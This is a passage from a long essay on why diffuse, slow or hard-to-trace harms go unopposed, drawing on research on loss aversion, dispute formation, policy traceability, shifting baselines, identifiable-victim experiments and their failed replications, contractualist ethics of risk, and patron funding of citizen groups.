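- Division confines the cut to some recipients, in the hope that the rest won't defend them. Reagan's proposal to cut benefits only for early retirees had this feature, although it didn't prevent the surge of letters.
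- Compensation gives something to the people who would object most, or exempts them from the cut.

Delay can also reduce resistance. Reagan's 1981 proposal would have hit people about to retire. Two years later, Congress agreed to raise the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but the increase began with people who turned 62 in 2000. Most of those affected were decades from retirement and had less reason to write to Congress. The cut in their lifetime benefits was still substantial, so the size of a loss is a poor guide to how much resistance it will meet.

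### When people feel threatened and do nothing

A loss can also leave people resigned. *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism* (Levine and Kline, 2019) used field and survey experiments on climate change messages. It found that arguments about losses could be less effective than arguments about gains at getting people to act, even when they were more persuasive. An organization that tests its messages only in opinion polls could therefore choose one that persuades people but discourages them from volunteering.

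One possible reason frightening messages can fail to move people to act is that they make people care more about stopping a harm but less confident that their help will matter. Suppose a message raises the value someone puts on stopping a harm from 50 to 100, but lowers their estimate of the chance that their help will matter from 30 percent to 10 percent. Their expected benefit from acting falls from 15 to 10, so they are less likely to act even though they care twice as much.

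Campaigns aimed at Latino Americans often emphasize the threat of stricter immigration policy. Cruz Nichols argues that such appeals can immobilize people by making them feel less equipped to respond. If so, a campaign might do better to pair the threat with something people can realistically achieve. The environmental phone calls came close to this by telling people what would make the governor reconsider and offering to connect them immediately.

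Whether people act depends on their resources as well as their confidence. Sociologists who developed resource mobilization theory in the 1970s argued that grievances alone can't explain protest, because grievances are common and protest is rare. They expected groups with more money, time and organization to be more likely to act. This would help explain why workers who fear automation may not campaign against it.

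Campbell explains in *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the introduction to her 2003 book, that older Americans were less politically active than younger ones in the 1950s, when Social Security was small. As the program grew, it gave them income, free time, a visible stake in what the government did, and an identity that parties and interest groups could appeal to. Recipients were then able to defend the program when politicians threatened it, and it continued to give them the means to do so.

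People on welfare also depended on the government for their income, and a cut could do them at least as much harm. But they had little money, and few organizations tried to recruit them. To get their benefits, they had to answer intrusive questions from caseworkers who seemed to have great discretion over their payments. Many concluded from this experience that they had little influence over the government. They took part in politics even less than their low incomes and education would predict, and their programs were cut more deeply.

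## Harms that are slow, hidden or hard to blame on anyone

Loss aversion can only affect people who realize that they have lost something. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps:

- Naming is recognizing that an experience has been harmful.
- Blaming is holding a person or organization responsible, and believing that something could be done about it.
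- Claiming is asking whoever is responsible for a remedy.

Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation, for example, used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they came to see their breathlessness as a problem, a step called naming. Holding the employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible was the next step, blaming, and asking for compensation was claiming.

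A victim can stop at any step in recognizing a harm, blaming someone for it and complaining. Somebody who grumbles about inflation may recognize the harm without blaming anyone. People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to complain even when they do.

Hearing about another victim can prompt people to act. A woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police for strip-searching her over a routine traffic offense. Hundreds of women then called the station with similar stories.

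Even a successful claim may do nothing for other victims. People injured by a defective product may want the manufacturer to make it safer, but a court will usually just award them money. Because the money goes only to those who sued, free riding hinders individual claims much less than it hinders organized resistance.

### Where victims drop out

Miller and Sarat (1980), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, used a telephone survey of 5,147 households in five American court districts to measure the later steps. They asked about 33 kinds of problem over the previous three years and excluded most of those worth less than $1,000. About 42 percent of households reported at least one grievance, meaning they had already named a harm and blamed someone for it. The table shows what happened to every 1,000 grievances.

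| Stage reached | All grievances | Accidents and other injuries | Discrimination | Problems after divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a claim | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Met resistance (a dispute) | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Used a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Went to court | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Having fewer disputes than claims can be good news, because a claim that the other side accepts never becomes a dispute. Most accident claims were accepted, which Miller and Sarat attribute to insurance companies' routine procedures.

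By contrast, seven in ten people with a discrimination grievance never asked for a remedy, and 58 percent of those who did got nothing. Miller and Sarat suggest that looking for another job or home may seem easier than fighting for one. Victims may also fear being seen as troublemakers, or be unsure whether the law covers what happened to them. A job applicant rejected by a screening algorithm may have even less information on which to base a claim.

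The high overall rate of claiming applies to fairly large losses. In Miller and Sarat's survey, people made a claim about 87 percent of their consumer grievances. In an earlier survey they cite, of consumers in 34 cities, people made a claim about only a third of their problems. The two surveys used different definitions of a problem, but we would expect a gap in this direction if small losses aren't worth arguing over.

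The survey also missed everyone who had dropped out before forming a grievance. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a commentary on this research, points out that many injuries could not be recorded because the victims never perceived them. Felstiner and colleagues thought that most victims drop out early, but they acknowledged that this is hard to measure. Asking shipyard workers about their symptoms, for example, may make them suspect that they are ill.

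They suggested working from a known rate of injury instead. Suppose that 30 percent of the people living downwind of a nuclear test site develop cancer, but only 10 percent of residents know that they have it. Two-thirds of the victims then cannot name their injury. If all the others blamed the test site, but made claims at the same rate as victims of discrimination, only about one victim in ten would seek a remedy.

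### Connecting a harm to an official

Organized resistance often asks a government to act, so it matters whether people hold officials responsible. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that to hold an official responsible, voters need to notice an effect, connect it to an identifiable government action, and see what that official contributed, for instance through a recorded vote.

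A large loss, such as losing a job, is easier to notice than a change of a few cents in the price of bread. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, explains Arnold's point that victims are also more likely to learn what is happening if they are in touch with one another. Homeowners near a toxic dump can talk to their neighbors about it, whereas people who lose part of their disability payments usually don't know anyone else in the same position.

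People have more trouble connecting an effect to a government action when more steps and uncertainties lie between the two. A sugar producer can see how a tariff affects profits, but a shopper who dislikes the price of sugar is unlikely to think of trade policy. This gives Pareto's consumers a second reason to do nothing, besides having so little at stake.

Politicians can make the connection harder to see by delaying the costs, as Congress did with the higher retirement age, or by letting a formula change payments automatically each year. According to *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), a reader's notes on the book, they can also avoid recorded votes, let the president choose which programs to cut, or put an unpopular measure into a large bill that members must accept or reject whole.

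Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, tested whether traceability affects votes by comparing two American job programs from the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers directly. The Public Works Administration paid private contractors, who then hired the workers. A county with close to the highest Works Progress Administration spending moved about 1.5 percentage points further towards the Democrats, who had created the program, than a county with close to the lowest. Public Works Administration spending had no detectable effect.

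This is good evidence that traceability matters for benefits, but people may look harder for someone to blame than for someone to thank. Some evidence against the theory also comes from a study Hamel cites, in which governors gained support after introducing a state tax credit, although most recipients of such credits don't realize the money comes from the government.

*The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments in which political elites responded to traceability but prospective voters did not. This may be because the voters were judging policies in advance, when they had no harm to trace, while politicians have to think about whom voters will blame later. If so, traceability could affect which harms governments allow even if voters never consciously consider it.

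Arnold's conditions fit best when a law causes the harm. If a company or a million drivers cause it, officials usually contribute by failing to prevent it, and there may be no vote to blame them for.

### Turning an accident into somebody's fault

In a 1989 article, the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people with a stake in a problem compete to explain its cause. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* lists the four kinds of explanation she described, which differ in whether someone acted on purpose and whether that person intended or knew of the consequences. The table applies each kind to the woman with lung disease who lives beside a busy road.

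| Causal story | Purposeful action? | Intended or known consequences? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | No | No | Still weather trapped the fumes near her house |
| Inadvertent | Yes | No | Planners built the road to ease traffic and did not foresee the fumes |
| Mechanical | No | Yes | Engine software switched off the pollution controls, as its designers intended |
| Intentional | Yes | Yes | A carmaker knew that the fumes made people ill and hid the evidence |

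It is hard to campaign against a harm that people see as an accident, so campaigners try to show that somebody is at fault. Those they accuse then try to present it as an accident again, or blame the victims. Carmakers used to attribute crashes mainly to bad driving. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader blamed the design of the cars. His argument didn't depend on crashes becoming more common, and it gave the public a few companies to hold responsible and Congress something to regulate.

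Stone thought that explanations based on complex systems were of little use in politics, because they don't identify anyone who is in control and could put things right. People whose injury has many small causes can therefore blame one culprit and be partly wrong, or explain the causes accurately and have nobody to fight. Stone's categories help describe these choices, but they don't predict which explanation people will believe.

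### How quickly people stop remarking on a change

People may also fail to name a harm because it arrives slowly. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how quickly unusual temperatures begin to seem normal. They collected 2.18 billion posts by Twitter users in the continental United States from between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a word list to pick out those about weather.

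For each county and week, the researchers compared the number of weather posts on Twitter with the temperature that week and with how much temperatures in the same week of earlier years had differed from the 1981–1990 average. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, the season, and lasting differences between counties. People posted more when cold weeks were unusually cold or when hot, humid weeks were unusually hot. But after about five years of similar temperatures, people no longer posted more about a cold spell. Interest in unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, though those estimates were less precise.

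People apparently stopped commenting because the temperatures no longer surprised them, even though they were no more comfortable than before. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still made them more negative after five to ten years.

The results suggest that people judge the weather against a moving baseline:

baseline = w₂ × T₂ + w₃ × T₃ + … + w₈ × T₈

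Here Tₖ is the temperature k years ago, and the weights, w, add up to 1. The baseline covers temperatures from two to eight years ago, and those from two to four years ago count most. Moore and colleagues applied this baseline to a climate model with high emissions. In the model, the United States warmed greatly during the 21st century, but on average 26 percent of years would still have seemed cooler than normal.

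The speed of a loss therefore matters separately from its size. Suppose that workers judge their wages in the same way, with equal weight on each of the seven years. If wages fall behind prices by one percent a year for 20 years, workers end up about 18 percent worse off, but their wages never seem more than about 5 percent below normal. If an employer makes the same 18 percent cut all at once, wages seem 18 percent below normal for the first two years, and the gap takes another six years to disappear. Workers who would strike over a gap of 10 percent would strike against the sudden cut but not the gradual one.

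### Whether social change works the same way

It's far from clear that people judge wages, or other social conditions, as they judge the weather. Few people keep a record of the temperature, but workers have old payslips, and a union can tell them how far their pay has fallen behind prices. The increases the law had promised pensioners in 1981 probably gave them a fixed reference point. Temperatures also vary so much from week to week that a slow trend is hard to notice, while the closure of one village shop after another is fairly obvious.

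The number of posts about a harm is also a poor measure of willingness to resist it. People may stop mentioning a problem because everyone already knows about it. Moore and colleagues found some preliminary evidence that recent local temperatures affect belief in climate change, but they didn't establish a connection with support for climate policy. People also base their beliefs about the climate on other things, including political ideology, according to Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*.

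An older version of the idea concerns generations instead of years. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so underestimated the total decline. This suggests that even experts can lose track of a slow change over decades, so the figure of two to eight years may apply only to weather. A moving baseline seems most likely for social changes that leave no familiar record and have no organization to remind people of what came before.

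### Why a visible harm can stay off the agenda

Even a harm that people can see and trace may not become a political issue. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighboring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law to control air pollution in 1949. Gary's air was also filthy, but the city didn't pass such a law until 1962.

Traceability does not seem to have been decisive, because Gary acted later than East Chicago even though a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary and East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep pollution off Gary's agenda for years. People expected the company to object and knew how much the town depended on it, so it hardly had to say anything. He also studied interviews from 51 American cities and found that pollution was less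 likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

Critics replied that Gary's residents may have thought the jobs were worth the smoke. This is hard to rule out, because contented and frightened people may both stay silent. Gary also had a stronger party organization, so the company's dominance was not the only difference between the towns. Whatever the explanation, Gary's smoke is an example of the unopposed harms that the lobbying studies left out.

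Some harms also go unseen by anyone with the power to stop them. The literary scholar Rob Nixon calls these "slow violence", which he defines in a 2011 book as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight". His examples include oil pollution and the toxic remains of wars. Journalists have no single dramatic event to report, and many of the victims are poor and live far from the people making the decisions.

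But many of the people Nixon writes about did resist. The Nigerian writer Ken Saro-Wiwa led a mass campaign by the Ogoni people against oil pollution in their homeland. The Ogoni already had a shared identity and territory, and they could name Shell as an opponent, which may have helped them organize even though the damage was slow. Nixon's idea is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why outsiders overlook a harm than as a prediction that its victims will do nothing.

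### Slow harms that people did resist

Leaded gasoline, tobacco and ozone loss all did their damage slowly but eventually met effective opposition. Like Croley's cases, these examples include only successes. In each case, relatively few companies produced the harmful product, which made it easier to find someone to blame.

Leaded gasoline caused both sudden and slow harm. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of poisoning from the lead additive. New York City and several other places soon banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales the next year. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. For decades after that, exhaust exposed nearly everyone to small amounts of lead without causing a similar outcry.

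The American government began to phase out lead in gasoline in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. Blood tests then made the slow harm much easier to see. Parents could learn their own child's lead level, and surveys using the tests showed that Americans' average level had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as the use of leaded gasoline declined. British campaigners could therefore point to both a victim and a source when they launched a national campaign in 1982. The British government agreed to move to unleaded fuel the following year.

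The main obstacle to organizing against tobacco was that smokers could easily blame themselves for the harm, and juries often agreed. Researchers had strong evidence by the early 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, but cigarette companies paid smokers almost nothing in court for the next four decades. Nonsmokers had not chosen the risk, and they could see whose cigarette was bothering them. They began forming campaign groups in the early 1970s, before there was good evidence that secondhand smoke caused cancer, so immediate annoyance probably helped to mobilize them against a much slower harm.

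Documents leaked in 1994 showed that a tobacco company had long known nicotine was addictive, which supported what Stone would call an intentional story. That year, American states began suing the industry for the cost of treating smokers. The companies could not argue that the plaintiffs had chosen to smoke, because the plaintiffs were states. In 1998, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

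No one could feel the ozone layer thinning. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage it. Many American shoppers stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs worldwide. The discovery let people date and picture a gradual loss, and its connection to a household spray can was easy to understand. But scientists, officials and a few environmental groups did most of the work to limit CFCs, so the case is better evidence that governments can act on a slow harm than that its millions of victims will organize.

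## Known victims and statistical victims

Statistical victims are people who will suffer a harm, or probably have, but whom nobody can yet identify. The people who escaped skin cancer because governments agreed to protect the ozone layer would otherwise have been statistical victims. In a 1968 essay, the American economist Thomas Schelling contrasted such people with a known victim. He wrote that strangers will flood the post office with small change for a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. But few people will cry or write a check if hospitals in Massachusetts will deteriorate without a sales tax and cause "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths".

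Schelling wanted to know how much a society should pay for safety. According to Banzhaf's *Retrospectives* (2014), he hoped to avoid putting a price on anybody's life by asking what people would pay for a small reduction in risk.

His contrast also bears on free riding. The victims of a diffuse harm may not organize, but outsiders might act for them if a campaign can find one victim to show the public. The member of the telephone tax coalition who wanted "a human face" was relying on this. If outsiders respond only to known victims, they won't act against a harm that has none.

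### Four differences between the girl and the patients

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, pointed out that known and statistical victims differ in several ways at once:

- Vividness: we know the girl's age and the color of her hair, and nothing about the patients.
- Certainty: she will die soon without the operation, while the number of hospital deaths is an estimate that could turn out too high.
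- Share of the group at risk: she is the only member of her group, so the operation saves all of it. The patients are a few people among millions of residents.
- Timing: her illness has already begun, but the hospitals have not yet deteriorated.

They wrote a pair of scenarios for each difference, with the same expected number of deaths in both. To test whether the share of the group saved mattered, for example, they described a road safety program that would save 25 lives a year. In one version these were all the people who died at a particular highway interchange, and in the other they were 25 of the 50,000 people who died on American roads. The table shows how many of the 86 people in this part of the study rated each version as more important.

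| Difference tested | Version closer to a known victim | Version closer to a statistical victim | Equally important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group at risk | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Harm has already occurred | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Another 41 people saw the two versions side by side, which made it obvious that the same number of lives was at stake. The preference for certainty mostly disappeared, but 21 people still chose the interchange and only three chose the national program. People therefore seem willing to defend a preference for saving a large share of a group. They may also have thought a program to end all deaths in one place was more likely to work.

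The first study gave some support to both certainty and the share of the group as explanations. In a second study, 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport showed no significant preference for preventing more certain deaths. Only the share of the group still had much support, though that result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Adding a photograph of an earthquake victim did not make people care more.

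If people respond to the share of a group that is harmed, ten deaths should cause more concern in a village of 200 than across a whole country, however good the photographs are. But campaigners have some choice over which group they emphasize. They may be able to present the woman with lung disease as one of four patients on her street instead of one of many thousands nationally.

### Giving to one child

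Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked people to donate to a charity that was building a house for a needy family. One version of the request said the charity had already chosen the family, and the other said it would choose one later. Neither version gave any information about the family, yet people donated more when it had already been chosen.

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) told 247 Israeli students about either one sick child or eight who would die without a drug. The drug would cost 1.5 million shekels in total, whether it saved one child or all eight. Students who learned the single child's name and age and saw a photograph offered an average of 84 shekels, while those given no details offered 47. For the group of eight, the averages were 43 with details and 44 without.

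These offers were hypothetical, but another experiment used real money. Each of 78 students had earned ten shekels and could give any amount of it. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for a group of eight, so each child in the group received about a sixteenth as much as the single child. Students also reported more distress about the single child, which Kogut and Ritov thought partly explained the difference.

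The best-known experiments appear in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). People on a Pennsylvania campus earned $5 for a survey and could then give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger, and saw her picture. Others read figures about millions of hungry people in Africa. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, while those who read the figures gave $1.17.

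Some participants first read a short explanation of how people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They then gave an average of $1.36 after reading Rokia's story and $1.26 after reading the figures. The explanation removed the inconsistency, but only by making people less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, showing the figures alongside her story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. A campaign that adds statistics to a victim's story might therefore raise less than it would with the story alone.

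But the two appeals differed in more than whether they identified a victim. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, note that Rokia's appeal had a photograph, told a story, was about a child and explained how a gift would help. The other appeal listed facts about whole populations, including adults, without a picture or an explanation of what the money would do.

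### What larger studies found

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen an identified victim would be more generous than one who had seen an unidentified victim about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The effect was close to zero in the three largest studies, one of which had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

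Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Maier and colleagues adjusted for this in 2023 and estimated 0.002. They also repeated two of the Rokia experiments with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a replication database, records the attempt as a failure. The estimated effect was zero to three decimal places, and identifying the victim plausibly explained no more than 0.3 percent of the variation in donations.

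Other researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 1,835 Americans, and it also failed to replicate. People offered about $3 of an imaginary $5 whether there was one child or eight, and whether or not they saw names and faces. The test was weakened because many participants offered the full $5 and could not have offered more. Participants did offer less when the children were Russian.

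*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people in total. Identifying a child changed how people felt but did not increase what they offered. In the first study, people asked to fund Christmas presents for 20 poor children offered an average of $64 with a photograph of one child and $73 without, a difference that could easily be chance. In another, a letter from the parents of a child with cancer drew lower offers than a description of the hospital's work.

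Most of these later studies used hypothetical donations, so they don't rule out an effect on real ones. But Hart and colleagues cite a test of a charity's actual letters that found no difference between those describing an identified victim and those giving statistics. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* also reports that the effect failed in field experiments.

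The evidence is more mixed on whether people give less as the number of victims grows. A meta-analysis of 95 samples, *Helping one or helping many?*, found that larger groups of victims tended to get less help. But an experiment reported in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* found more compassion for several children than for one.

There is now very little support for the claim that a name and a face reliably make people much more generous. There may be a small effect for a single photographed child in poverty, the case in which Lee and Feeley found it most reliable. There is better evidence that people often offer about the same for eight victims as for one, so a harm eight times as large may get no more help from outsiders. Schelling's contrast could also be right for other reasons, since his example compares a gift to a dying child with a tax that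 everybody would have to pay.

### From donations to laws

A donor can help one child and ignore the rest, but a law has to apply to everyone in the same position. A story about one person may also lead the audience to ask what that person did wrong. Hart and colleagues describe research by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare programs more after seeing reports about poverty in general than after seeing ones about a single poor person. In an earlier study by Hart, people supported climate policies more after reading about a threat to many polar bears than about a threat to one.

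Hart and colleagues therefore tested donations and politics together. They showed 924 Americans an appeal about one poor single mother, five such mothers, millions of them, or one mother along with the millions. The version people saw made no significant difference to how much they offered to donate, whether they supported government aid, or how willing they were to volunteer, a measure that included writing to Congress and joining a march. A second study of 1,085 people, based on Rokia's story, found no difference either. In the first study, people supported aid more when the mothers lived in the United States than when they lived in Kenya, so whether victims are compatriots seems to matter more than whether they are named.

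These are survey answers, and the respondents did not have to protest. Actual cases show the effect a known victim can have, but they are hard to interpret. In September 2015, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned on the way to Europe. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *One Picture Broke the Heart of the World* (2016) shows that internet searches for "Syria" and "refugees" surged that month, although the war was already more than four years old. Within a week of the photograph's publication, the British government promised to take 20,000 Syrian refugees. But huge numbers of people were arriving in Europe at the time, so the government had other reasons to act.

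Known victims have also lost political disputes. Jenni and Loewenstein mention the 1993 debate over a free trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Opponents could point to particular workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could not say who would get the jobs they predicted. Congress approved the agreement. In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for most transplants for people on Medicaid, the health program for the poor, and put money into care for pregnant women. A seven-year-old boy with leukemia then died while his family was trying to raise money for a bone marrow transplant. His case caused an outcry, but early the next year legislators declined to restore the funding, even though nobody could name the women and babies who benefited from the change.

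A known victim may matter more in court than in public opinion, because a lawsuit for damages generally needs a plaintiff who can describe an injury, whether or not anyone sympathizes with them. The families suing AI companies over chatbots can describe one.

### Is it right to favor known victims?

Jenni and Loewenstein found scholars divided over whether the preference for saving known victims over statistical ones is irrational or humane. Schelling did not think it was economically irrational, according to a column by the economist Robert Frank quoted on Econlib. A community that spends millions on a trapped miner but refuses $200,000 for a guardrail may care more about not abandoning someone in distress. That would explain the spending, but not whether the community owes more to the miner than to the drivers.

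Suppose a government can afford either to rescue one trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or to buy safety equipment for 100,000 other workers, each of whom has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying without it. The equipment would save about ten lives, so a government that only counted lives would buy it.

Contractualism can give the opposite answer. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to others by principles they could not reasonably reject. On this view, we compare individuals' objections one by one instead of adding them up across a group. In the ex ante version, each person's objection depends on their prospects at the time of the decision. The miner can object to near-certain death, while each worker can object only to a 1 in 10,000 risk, so the miner's objection is by far the strongest.

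This argument favors the miner because the risk is concentrated, not because we know the miner's name or have seen a photograph, so it resembles Jenni and Loewenstein's finding about the share of a group. If the argument is right, people facing a diffuse risk have a weaker moral claim than people facing a concentrated one, even when the diffuse risk will kill more people.

The ex post version is instead based on who ends up harmed. About ten of the workers will die without the equipment, and each will lose as much as the miner would. On this view, our ignorance of their names does not reduce their loss. The miner's objection is then no stronger than any of theirs, so if numbers may break a tie, the government should buy the equipment.

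Johann Frick defended the ex ante version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with an example about a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. We can produce only one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but leaves each with a limp for life.
- The second fully protects 999,000 children but cannot work for 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified.
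- The third gives every child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

The second and third vaccines would each leave about 1,000 children dead. Frick argued that it would be wrong to choose the second over the first, because the 1,000 known children would die to spare the others a limp. But the third can be justified to every child if avoiding the limp is worth a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The ex post version has trouble treating the two differently, since somebody dies either way. It may also forbid ordinary activities such as flying, because a crash will eventually kill someone on the ground, who loses far more than any passenger would lose by taking the train.

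Caspar Hare gave another reason to judge by prospects in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016). A doctor with one patient may do what is best for that patient, given what the doctor knows. So if a million doctors each give one child the third vaccine, none of them acts wrongly, and it is hard to see why it would be wrong for one official to make the same choice for all million children.

Critics reply that this makes too much depend on what we know. Suppose the names of the 1,000 children whom the second vaccine cannot help are in an unopened file. Each child then seems to have a 1 in 1,000 risk, and officials could justify the second vaccine by leaving the file closed. Judging by prospects also seems to allow scientists to pick one person by lottery for a fatal experiment, if everyone's chance of benefiting outweighs their small chance of being picked. Frick answered the lottery case by requiring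 that each stage of a plan be justifiable to everyone at the time it is carried out. The experiment fails this test because, at the last stage, the scientists would have to justify it to a known person who is about to die.

Frick treated contractualism as only one part of morality, so a large enough difference in the number of lives can outweigh the miner's stronger individual claim to be rescued by the government. This seems the most plausible position, but it leaves open how many statistical deaths are enough.

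### Harmless torturers

Many diffuse harms also have diffuse causes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference made by any single turn, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain, and each torturer has plainly done something terrible.

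The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but each torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought they were still acting wrongly. One explanation is that a pain can become slightly worse without the victim being able to tell. Another is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause great harm, even if it makes no noticeable difference alone.

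Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that we don't need the second explanation. If a thousand turns cause agony, the victim must notice a change at some point. Suppose that happens at every 50th turn, giving 20 equal steps. A torturer who doesn't know how many turns came before has a 1 in 50 chance of completing a step for any given victim, and each step is a twentieth of the whole torture. The expected harm is therefore a thousandth of a full torture per victim, or one full torture across a thousand victims, the same as under the old method.

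This calculation depends on the torturer not knowing the count. If exactly 1,020 torturers come every day, any one of them could stay at home and the victims would feel no difference, because the last step comes at the 1,000th turn. Julia Nefsky also objected that there may be no precise turn at which the pain becomes noticeably worse, and so no step for anyone to complete. People who find these replies convincing have to accept either that each torturer does nothing wrong or Parfit's idea that they are responsible for what they do together.

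Parfit's victims know they are in agony. But suppose the switches turn gradually over years, and each victim compares today only with last week. At every point, the victim could honestly report that nothing had changed. If victims also judge their condition against a moving baseline, as people seem to do with the weather, they may never complain. Their silence at each step would not show that the whole sequence was harmless, or that they would have agreed to it at the start.

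The moral case is weaker if the loss never accumulates for anyone. When a million people each lose too little comfort to notice, something bad has happened only if people can be harmed in ways they cannot notice. A contractualist who does not add up different people's objections would give these people almost no claim against one person with a serious loss.

An act may also cause harm without harming any particular person. Hare discussed such cases in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012). If planners had moved the busy road, everyone nearby would have lived slightly differently, and there may be no fact about which of them would have stayed healthy. That makes it harder for anyone to claim compensation, even though moving the road could have reduced lung disease in the neighborhood.

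Parfit's argument also applies to people who could help. He imagined ten thousand wounded men suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people who each have a pint of water. If they pour the water into a cart that shares it equally, each pint gives each man too little to notice, yet it seems clear that they should do it. In Olson's account, a member of a latent group keeps a dollar because nobody would notice if it were missing. On Parfit's view, that person may have a moral reason to send the dollar, even though sending it leaves them worse off.

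## Who pays for and leads the defense of diffuse interests

One person who cares enough about a latent group's cause may give a million dollars, even if moral appeals don't persuade most of the group to give anything. A patron is a foundation, government, company or wealthy individual that pays for an organization whose beneficiaries do not fund it themselves. Free riding doesn't stop patrons, because they can act without anyone else's contribution.

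In Olson's account, a member will pay for a whole campaign if their own share of the gain is greater than the cost. A patron may have no share of the gain, so the condition is slightly different. The patron pays if

p × W > C

where W is the most the patron would give to be sure of success, p is how much the campaign raises the chance of success, and C is its cost. In the earlier example, a $1 million campaign could save a million people $100 each. Suppose a foundation would give $5 million to be sure of stopping the harm, and thinks the campaign adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success. The campaign is then worth $1.5 million to the foundation, so it pays the bill and the million people all free ride.

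A patron may only have to pay to start a group. Mailing a letter to a million people at a dollar each costs $1 million. If one in a hundred joins and pays $30 a year, the dues bring in $300,000 a year. None of these members would have paid for the mailing, but their dues can keep a small office open.

This solution depends on what patrons care about. If no rich person, company or official objects to a harm, it will still go unopposed. This may be one reason American citizen groups have mostly pursued environmental causes and seldom those of the unemployed.

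### How citizen groups got started

In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, the political scientist Jack Walker (1983) tested how much patrons matter. He sent questionnaires to 913 national membership groups in a Washington directory, leaving out unions and individual companies, and got usable replies from 564. The table shows how many groups had received outside financial help when they started.

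| Members of the group | Groups answering | Had outside help at the start |
|---|---|---|
| People or firms in profit-making work | 174 | 34% |
| A mixture of profit-making and nonprofit work | 66 | 56% |
| People or bodies in public or nonprofit work | 190 | 60% |
| Anyone who wants to join (citizen groups) | 115 | 89% |

Walker's explanation is that trade associations can start on tiny budgets because their members often know one another already and can charge travel to their employers. A citizen group's potential members are numerous and mostly strangers, so the group needs a fairly large staff before it has many members to pay for one.

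Among citizen groups founded after 1945, 68 percent had start-up gifts from individuals, 39 percent had foundation grants and 10 percent had government grants. Individuals were also the patrons most willing to take risks. Of the groups that received money from individuals, 42 percent got it at the start with no other kind of patron involved. For government money, the figure was 13 percent, and most government support went to groups already running.

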